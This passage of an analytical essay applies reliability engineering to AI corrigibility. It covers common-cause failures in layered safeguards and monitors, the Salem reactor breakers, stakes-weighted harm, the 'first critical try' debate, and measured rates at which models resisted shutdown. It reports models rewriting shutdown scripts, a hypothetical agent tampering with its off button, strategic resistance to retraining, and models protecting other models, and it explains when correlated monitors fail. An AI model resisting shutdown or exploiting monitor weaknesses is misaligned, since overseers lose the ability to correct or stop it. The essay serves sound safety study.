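This was one experiment on one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that people can't calculate the reliability of N-version programming by multiplying failure rates, not that the method is useless. Joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts, far below the factor of 1,000 in the example above. Still, copies of one model have much more in common than 27 students do. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says interest in the method has revived because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. If the same model writes all the versions, its typical mistakes could turn up in each of them.

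### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Besides relying on a model's obedience, operators can monitor agents for signs that they have kept working after a stop order, and cut off access for those that have. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, and harm occurs only if both fail. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Engineers write this fraction as β (beta), and the chance that both fail is roughly

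P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The pair therefore fails about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times as often as it would if failures were independent. Nearly all of that rate comes from the shared term.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
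| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third safeguard barely changes the result. Halving the shared fraction to 5% would help much more, since two safeguards would then fail together only about once in 1,700 demands. The last column is somewhat pessimistic because its figures are calculated as if every shared cause disabled all three safeguards. IGEM, a British professional body for gas engineers, notes that the basic beta model applies to pairs and that β needs adjusting for larger groups.

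### Two breakers at Salem

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two circuit breakers for shutting down its Unit 1 reactor in an emergency, and opening either one was enough. On 25 February 1983, during a routine start-up, an automatic shutdown signal reached both breakers and neither opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later. Before that month, no US commercial nuclear plant had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reactor was at low power, and the failure did no damage.

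The next day, in response to NRC questions, the plant's staff re-examined a computer printout and found that both breakers had also failed on 22 February. That time, the operators had shut the reactor down by hand for their own reasons about three seconds after the breakers failed, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) for that day. Because the reactor had stopped, nobody realised that the automatic system had failed, and the plant started up again with both breakers faulty. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

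The fault was in a small latching device on each breaker that was supposed to release when the automatic signal arrived. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists dirt, wear and lack of lubrication among several causes that had probably combined. The staff had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. After a breaker stuck at the plant's other reactor in January 1983, they did clean and lubricate the devices on all of Unit 1's breakers, but they didn't follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The investigators suspected that this improper lubrication had caused corrosion, so the attempted repair may have given both breakers the same new fault.

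Routine tests did not catch the problem. Each month the staff tested one of the two breakers by opening it with the latching device, so each breaker went two months between these tests. They also opened the breakers weekly, but with a second device that the automatic signal did not operate. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they first failed together.

The operators' manual switch did use the second device, which is presumably why it opened breakers that the automatic signal could not. After Salem, the NRC required plants with this type of breaker to connect the second device to the automatic signal too, and to test the two devices independently (*Issue 75*).

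The same thing could happen with an AI agent. If an agent ignores a stop order and an engineer then kills its process, a careless operator would log this as a successful shutdown. Operators have to record which safeguard stopped the agent. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model to fix one fault might introduce a new fault into every copy.

### What reactor records show

*Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984 – 1995* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999) used records from 53 US plants to estimate how often Westinghouse's automatic shutdown systems would fail. The estimate was about 2.2 failures per 100,000 demands, with common-cause failures contributing 95%. Yet for a typical type of component, the chance of a joint failure that would disable the system was only 0.2% to 8% of the chance that a single component would fail. The tenth in the example above is therefore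 a little pessimistic for this equipment. But even when only a small fraction of component failures are shared, they cause most system failures once redundancy has made independent failures very rare. The estimates are uncertain because complete common-cause failures were so rare that the results depend partly on the statistical assumptions.

Shutdown systems made by Babcock & Wilcox show how much a backup's design matters. In NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*, common-cause failures account for more than 99% of the chance of failure. At the Oconee plant, the main system and its automatic backup drop different groups of control rods into the reactor, and an operator who can also trigger a shutdown by hand cuts the remaining risk by about 99%. At Davis-Besse, both systems drop the same rods, and the operator cuts the remaining risk by only 48%, probably because an operator can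 send a missing signal but can't free a stuck rod.

*Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes three sources of shared failure. Functional dependencies come from shared services such as a power supply, spatial dependencies from a shared location, and inherent dependencies from shared characteristics of the components. Rough equivalents for an AI agent and its monitor would be a shared login system, a shared data centre, and shared weights. ONR does not accept identical components as sufficient proof of redundancy. It recommends diversity, meaning components that work in different ways, and segregation, meaning distance or barriers between them.

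### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also rely on layers of training methods to make a model behave well, including when people correct it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how much the weaknesses of these methods overlap. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1, and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the methods always fail together.

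Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail to provide safety:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models begin to fake good behaviour early in their training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
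- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate a model's outputs) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
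| AI feedback (an AI rates them by written principles) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate (two AIs argue before a human judge) | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering (developers alter a model's internal patterns) | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
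| Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains but does not pursue goals) | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques need few resources and fit easily into current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, a model that accepts shutdown only when it detects signs that it is in training will get good ratings from both human and AI evaluators. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only poor generalisation clearly affects both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

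These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and did not measure anything. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early faking or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. The analysis can therefore help in choosing which combinations to test, but it can't provide a value for β. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because they work so differently from the techniques in the table.

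### Copies that check each other

Having many copies can also make a system safer. A bank doesn't need every cashier to be honest, because a second person counts the money and an auditor checks them both. A company with thousands of AI agents could similarly have some review the work of others and tolerate a few that misbehave, which it couldn't do with a single system that did everything.

Suppose three reviewers each judge whether an agent needs stopping, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. If any one reviewer can stop the agent, they would miss only one in a million necessary stops, but they would wrongly stop about 3% of harmless agents. ONR similarly warns that each extra pressure-relief valve adds to the risk that one opens when it shouldn't.

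Shared errors weaken this scheme considerably. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a hypothetical case they considered realistic, in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. Taking a majority vote of five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

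Majority voting among copies of a model can correct random errors, but it makes errors more frequent on inputs that each copy gets wrong more than half the time. If a model mistakes a certain kind of genuine stop order for a fake 90% of the time, a majority of three copies will do so 97% of the time.

A good reviewer therefore has to make different mistakes from the agent that it reviews. If the agent and the reviewer come from different development processes, A and B, the Eckhardt–Lee formula becomes

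P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. It can even be negative, if each does well where the other does badly, and the pair then beats independence. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, showed that using diverse development methods reduces the chance of simultaneous failure.

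A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice if it fails independently of the agent. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of demands. With a reviewer that fails on 5% of demands, independently of the agent, both would fail on 1 demand in 2,000. With a reviewer that fails on only 1% of demands, but shares half of those failures with the agent, both would fail on about 1 in 200. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways.

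An independent reviewer needs more than different weights from the agent's. If it relies on the agent's account of its work, or reads the same malicious web page, it can be misled by the same text. It also needs a way to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation, and it must not side with the agent, which is a concern because models have protected other models in experiments. Human institutions try to separate people's information, powers and interests for similar reasons, and they don't always succeed.

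Even a careful developer would struggle to prove that two safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. ONR addresses this problem in nuclear plants by expecting designers to limit the reliability they claim for redundant equipment, however many components they install.

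## Why a few high-stakes episodes can dominate the risk

An agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop adds one to the failure count, whether it is summarising a document or deleting a hospital's records. A developer who wants to know how much damage a model is likely to do must therefore also weigh each failure by its harm.

### Expected harm

Sort correction demands into kinds. For each kind *k*, let *fₖ* be the number of demands a year, *qₖ* the probability of failing one, and *hₖ* the average harm that a failure does. Then

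expected harm per year = Σ *fₖ* × *qₖ* × *hₖ*

The model in the running example receives 365,000 correction demands a year. Suppose one in 10,000 is critical, or about 36 a year, and that a failure on a critical demand does a million times as much harm as a failure on a routine one. Ignoring a routine demand might waste $10 of computing, while ignoring a critical one might cost $10 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

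| | Same failure rate on all demands (1 in 10,000) | Failure rate of 1 in 100 on critical demands only |
|---|---|---|
| Routine failures a year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Critical failures a year | 0.00365 (one in 274 years) | 0.365 (one in 2.7 years) |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Expected routine harm a year | $365 | $365 |
| Expected critical harm a year | $36,500 | $3.65 million |

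Even if the model fails at the same rate on critical demands as on other demands, the critical ones account for 99% of the expected harm. If it failed 100 times as often on critical demands alone, its overall failure rate would rise by only about 1%, but the expected harm would be about 99 times as high.

That change would take more than a thousand years to stand out in the overall failure count, because it adds only about 0.36 failures a year, while chance alone moves the yearly count up or down by about six. Operators who log failures by severity could spot it much sooner, but only after critical failures had occurred. The worse model has a 67% chance of at least one critical failure within three years.

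### When the worst cases matter less

Let *c* be the share of demands that are critical, *m* the harm of a critical failure divided by that of a routine one, and *k* the failure rate on critical demands divided by the rate on routine ones. When *c* is small, critical demands cause most of the expected harm if

*c* × *m* × *k* > 1

The product is 100 in the first column of the table and 10,000 in the second. With equal failure rates, routine failures would dominate if critical ones were less than 10,000 times as harmful, or if critical demands were rarer than one in a million. Routine failures would also dominate if the model were over 100 times more reliable on critical demands. It is plausible that the model would be somewhat more reliable on them, because operators may word and sign their most serious orders especially carefully, and developers may train hardest on those orders.

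Recovery can also reduce the harm from the worst cases, since *hₖ* should count only the harm that remains after people intervene. But if operators reverse 90% of routine failures, they would have to reverse 99.9% of critical ones to make the two contributions in the first column equal. That would be difficult because many critical failures are irreversible.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then collect a model's mistakes and retrain it before the damage grows large. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can cause that much damage before developers can retrain the model. A low average failure rate is therefore good evidence of safety in a low-stakes setting but weak evidence in a high-stakes one.

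A routine demand can also become critical if a common cause makes many copies fail at once. One agent that ignores a routine order wastes a few dollars, but 4,200 agents that ignore it together could overload a service that people depend on.

### Why the failure rate may rise with the stakes

So far the higher failure rate on critical demands has been an assumption. There are at least three reasons to expect it.

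An agent can have more to lose from a shutdown when its task is worth more. The score-maximising agent from the first section can give up 1 point to tamper with the shutdown button, which cuts the chance of a shutdown from one in two to one in ten. If its task is worth *V* points, it expects 0.5*V* without tampering and 0.9(*V* − 1) with it, so it tampers only when *V* is above 2.25. Testers who gave this agent only tasks worth 2 points would never see it tamper, however many tests they ran.

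This argument describes an idealised agent, and real systems may not fit it. In a talk on AI alignment, Carlsmith (2025) says such an agent must plan coherently, care about outcomes over a fairly long period, and face options that make seizing power worthwhile. An agent that wants a cup of coffee in the next five minutes, for example, has no reason to seize power. Carlsmith illustrates the third condition with an office worker who could embezzle money. The company relies partly on the worker's honesty, but also on security and the threat of prison, which deter the worker less as the theft gets easier. The blackmail test described earlier shows that a model can resist when it has a lot to lose. Showing that the stakes raised the failure rate would require running the same test with only the stakes changed.

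A model that fails deliberately can choose a critical demand, while an accidental failure falls on one only by chance. Suppose a model fails once in a year's 365,000 demands. If the failure falls at random, its expected cost is about $1,010. If the model deliberately refuses a critical demand, the cost is $10 million. The failure rate is the same in both cases and is better than the SIL 4 range.

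The usual way of fixing faults would also fail on a model that behaved like this. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* (2024), Alexander describes a trained model's behaviour as a landscape of peaks and troughs, good in situations like those it trained on and worse elsewhere. Developers can look for the troughs, for instance by tempting the model to misbehave, and train them away one by one. Alexander argues that this works only if the model isn't hiding them.

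Alexander and Carlsmith both point to experiments in which a Claude model strategically resisted retraining. These show that a model can behave differently to protect its goals from modification, which is some evidence that a model could hide its goals. There is little evidence that a model would wait to act on them, and no experiment they describe shows one obeying for months in order to resist at a critical moment.

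**Operators are more likely to correct an agent when something is already wrong.** Suppose one episode in 1,000 goes badly wrong, perhaps because a malicious web page misleads the agent. If operators interrupt half of these episodes and one in 2,000 of the others, they correct about one episode in 1,000 overall, as in the running example, and about half of their corrections go to agents in trouble.

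Suppose also that a healthy agent ignores one order in 100,000 and an agent in trouble ignores one in 100. A tester who interrupts episodes at random would measure a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000. In real use, the rate for the same model would be about 1 in 200, or 250 times higher.

The selection effect follows from how people use corrections, but the claim that trouble makes an agent less obedient needs evidence. It seems likely when the trouble and the disobedience have the same cause, since an attacker who can persuade an agent to steal data can also tell it to ignore stop orders. The evidence is clearer that unusual conditions expose gaps in training. Alexander recalls that ChatGPT once refused to explain how to make methamphetamine, but answered when someone typed the question in alternating capital letters. That failure involved a harmful request, not a correction, so it supports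 the mechanism but doesn't show how often agents resist correction.

### Whether smaller failures come first

Even a high failure rate on critical demands might be manageable if smaller failures with the same cause came first, because developers could find and fix the fault in time. Researchers disagree about how far developers can count on such warnings, especially for AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity.

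Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that developers will have to succeed on the "first critical try", a phrase from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He makes the argument most fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of its examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems after launch. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander's battery was wearing out, and the engineers sent an update to manage it. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which left the lander unable to receive a correction.

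The Viking case bears on corrigibility because people can use a working correction mechanism to repair almost any other fault, but not one that disables the mechanism itself.

Yudkowsky also discusses the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. Similarly, people can safely experiment only on AI systems that can't kill everyone, and a system that reasons well will know whether it can. Its behaviour when the stakes are low is therefore a poor test of whether to trust it when they are much higher.

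Engineers would call this a gap between reliability and robustness. Reliability is how often a system works under given conditions, and robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions change. A shutdown valve might close 9,999 times out of 10,000 in a warm workshop and then freeze open on its first winter night. More tests in the same workshop would not reveal the problem. Engineers can predict such a failure if they understand how cold affects the valve, but nobody understands language models that well.

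Engineers also usually know exactly what a device should do in every condition that matters. Nobody could specify this for an AI that runs a company for years and invents new lines of business. Accepting correction is easier to specify, because "stop when an authorised person tells you to" means much the same whatever the business. But developers still have to make the model follow this rule in situations they can't list in advance.

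#### What makes a try critical

A first critical try can carry little risk. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the water contains deadly poison, but nobody worries because the water is almost certainly fine. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real attempt. The concern about AI therefore also depends on the claim that the safer conditions will not be similar enough.

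Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first time that AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways in which this could happen:

- One system could do it alone.
- Several systems could do it by coordinating.
- Several systems could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- Several systems could do it without coordinating, even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

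The last three require several systems to fail, so shared causes matter a lot. For example, a war could make it easier for many systems to seize power at once, even if they never communicated. If the attempts are months apart, people have more time to deal with each one. Carlsmith thinks developers should try to ensure that no single system ever has the first kind of power.

In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes making a system more capable from giving it dangerous options. Developers can make a system more capable while keeping it confined, test it thoroughly, and only then let it act more freely. Doing both at once is worse because people face a new system and a new danger together. Testing the confined system removes one difference between test and use, but the system may still recognise that it is confined.

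#### The case for visible warnings

In *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, disputes the idea that there is only one try. The book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares building ever more powerful AI to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more money but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak expects capabilities to grow continuously and people to hand over responsibility in steps.

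In the discussion below the post, Barak responds to an analogy from the book's online supplement, about testing a co-worker named Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Barak says there would really be many generations of Bobs, starting with an intern's work, then managing teams, and perhaps later running a real town and a province. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly, at a time when AI systems do nothing else perfectly. Barak therefore expects increasingly large failures long before one that could kill everyone. Barak allows that disaster could still follow, since humanity may have "had many shots and missed them all".

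Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. Another commenter illustrated how a gradual change can produce a sudden failure. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it won't try until the chance reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and then tries to take over.

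Barak answered that there would be many copies, and models from several companies, so people might catch some attempts. Having many systems helps if they decide independently, but copies that all make the same judgement would give no more warning than a single system.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Barak that people will probably be able to study AI systems that hide their intentions, but described a way this could fail. If systems can hide reliably above capability level X but can take over only at a much higher level Y, researchers could study only the systems below X, which hide badly, and would have to hope that their methods still worked at Y. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, doubted that there would be useful near misses, such as an AI that takes over its company's data centre before people catch it, because progress will be too fast.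 He also warned that tests detect only some kinds of misalignment, so results could improve while the undetected kinds get worse. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming (covertly pursuing hidden goals) similarly predicted that observed misbehaviour will fall to zero and look like progress.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims that experiments on weaker systems will not teach enough, not that they will teach nothing. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who commented on the 2026 essay, accepts that there will be critical tries. He thinks that work on weaker systems can substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe at each one, and that the essay contains no argument about how much. Greenblatt likewise called the disagreement quantitative. Historical examples can't settle this, because both successes and failures are easy to find. Another commenter on Barak's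 post noted, for example, that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

#### Same cause or different cause

In the running example, small failures will nearly always come first. Even if the model fails 1 in 100 critical demands, there is only a 1% chance that its first failure of the year is a critical one. But most of those small failures may come from misread commands or from agents hurrying to finish their tasks. Fixing them would not stop a model that is waiting for a better moment to resist.

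Developers can get a warning before a critical failure only if its cause also produces smaller failures. If one cause produces ten moderate failures for every critical one, in random order, the chance that the critical failure comes first is only 1 in 11. Developers would then usually get a warning, though they would still have to recognise the cause and fix it.

This makes Barak's position strong for lost commands, misjudged priorities and clumsy resistance, which current models already display. It is weaker for covert evasion, because a model that is good at hiding would look the same as one with nothing to hide. Hubinger (2025) similarly argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence so far does little to rule out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes making it a top priority to catch and fix misalignment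 in early powerful systems, even if nobody can prevent it, a strategy that depends on being able to detect the misalignment.

Developers will keep building new systems, so there will also be more than one critical try. If each of ten generations has a 2% chance of an irrecoverable failure, the total chance is about 18%. If the chance starts at 2% and halves with each generation, the total is about 4%. What people learn between generations therefore matters, even if they never see a catastrophe.

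### Could better safety make the first failure worse?

Learning from small failures is possible only if systems fail while the damage would still be small. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) use this point to argue against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would only make the fall worse.

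Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

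It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

To see when the argument works, suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ a year, and the harm of a failure starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, after which the danger ends. The expected harm of the first failure is the integral of λe^(−λ*t*) × 2ᵗ from *t* = 0 to 10. If development continues after each failure, the expected harm of all failures is the integral of λ × 2ᵗ over the same period.

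| Failures a year (λ) | Chance of any failure in ten years | Expected harm of the first failure | Expected harm of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 3.1 | 1,476 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 63 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 14 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cutting the failure rate from 1 to 0.1 a year makes the first failure about 20 times worse in expectation, as the three philosophers fear. Cutting the rate further brings that expected harm back down, because there may be no failure at all. The expected harm of all failures combined falls with every cut. The argument therefore works only if safety measures are good enough to delay a failure but not to prevent it, and if only the first failure counts.

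Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, including the optimists' view that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. If the harm of a failure doubles every year, the failure rate would have to more than halve every year for the expected harm to shrink. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this can continue. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, each improvement gets harder as safety nears perfection, and even a brief period when danger outruns safety could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't make failure certain, especially if the dangerous period is limited.

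Supporters of mitigation expect failures and try to limit the damage. For example, handles on a cliff would help a climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues concede that such measures make their second premise harder to assess, but argue that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and that some harms, such as death, can't be undone.

A third group, the holists, object to looking only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times deadlier, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are certain, but reply that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Holists could also say that people learn from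 failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes each climb worse, it makes a series of climbs worse too. This reply is less convincing, because AI companies don't go back to the ground after a failure. If they carry on from the same height, the last column of the table applies, and more safety is always better.

An early failure would be worth having only if it made people stop or change course and no safer measure could do the same. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper objected that it overlooks the main measure many people worried about AI want, which is to pause development. A pause would keep the danger from growing. Corrigibility is somewhat similar, since people can halt a model that reliably accepts correction before it becomes more dangerous.

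The argument is stronger when a developer reduces only the failures that people see. Suppose the model in the running example still fails one in 100 critical demands, but its developer makes it ten times more reliable on routine ones. This reduces expected harm by about $330 a year. If companies respond to the better record by giving the model ten times as much critical work, expected harm rises from $3.65 million a year to $36.5 million.

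## How often models have resisted correction in tests and in use

The calculations so far have used made-up failure rates. In tests, researchers have measured rates from 0% to more than 99%. Some of that variation is between models, but a single model can also go from almost always obeying to almost always resisting when researchers reword or move one instruction.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

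The best-known figures come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. This is the experiment from the first section, in which a model working through maths problems learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown script. A run counted as resistance only if the model got around the shutdown, for instance by rewriting the script.

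Thorstad recounts that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instructions about it. When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the message said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

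Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. Developers use this prompt for standing instructions. It comes before the user's message and is supposed to carry more authority. The highest rate of resistance, 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%), came from Grok 4, which had explicit instructions not to interfere. Its resistance rose from 93% to 97% under firmer wording, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Similar wording in the user's message cut Grok 4's rate to 2%, so placement probably explains most of the difference between the system prompt and user message results.

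Palisade also told some models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Every model that got this warning resisted substantially more. Palisade cautioned that the warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably worked out that the situation was fictional.

### Google DeepMind's clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a much stricter standard for compliance. The model counted as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. When it wasn't told in advance to accept a shutdown, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In most of the others it did something fairly innocent, such as submitting its answers early, saving its work or reading the script. When it was told in advance, it complied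 84% of the time.

The researchers then told the model that shutdown came before everything else and that it should comply by continuing to request problems. Compliance rose to 100% in 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% in another 1,000 runs when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully over 500 runs.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication of Palisade's test on o4-mini. With Palisade's wording, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With Google DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

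These zeros are good evidence that the instructions cause a large drop, but they don't show that the failure rate is very low. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Google DeepMind also says that resistance might return in a modified environment or over more runs.

### Results on newer models

The same pattern has appeared in models from late 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. When warned only that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). That rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun received no money from DeepSeek and used the company's public interface.

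Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that this larger model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% with added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but it agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Anyone quoting a failure rate for the model has to say which guardrails were in place. This matters especially for DeepSeek, because people can download the model and run it without guardrails. Both groups found that the models often recognised that they were being tested, which makes the failure rates harder to interpret.

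The widest recent comparison is ShutdownMod, the test by Biyani and colleagues that inserts stop requests into recorded work sessions. They collected 63,000 responses from seven models, using six kinds of request at ten points in each session. When models could check the request's digital signature, they failed to stop 0.8% of the time overall in sessions from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), 3.6% in sessions from Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) and 1.4% in sessions from SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with a coding agent).

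The table gives the failure rates on the first two sets, with and without the signature check. Each rate with the check is based on 3,000 responses, and each rate without it on about 300. The last column shows how many of 32 fake stop orders the model obeyed when it could not check them.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake orders obeyed |
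|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

These rates are mostly far lower than Palisade's, but the tests differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that models have improved. For example, in Palisade's test a model had to agree to a shutdown by running a command that looked like part of its task, while ShutdownMod offers an explicit option to stop.

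Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never ignored a stop request on Terminal-Bench when it could verify the sender, but it did so 23% of the time when it couldn't. Some of those cases may reflect sensible caution about fake orders. Adding a signature check to the surrounding software lets developers reduce how often a model ignores real stop requests without making it more likely to obey fake ones.

The check does not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. The timing of a request also affected models differently. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start of a session to 2.9% near the end, largely because it stopped calling the requests suspicious. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, and across models more of the late failures came with the excuse that the work was nearly done.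 A developer who tested models only by interrupting sessions halfway through would miss both trends.

### Resisting the correction of other models

Most of these tests measure whether a model will accept its own shutdown. Companies increasingly use agents to supervise other agents, so it also matters whether a model will help people correct another model.

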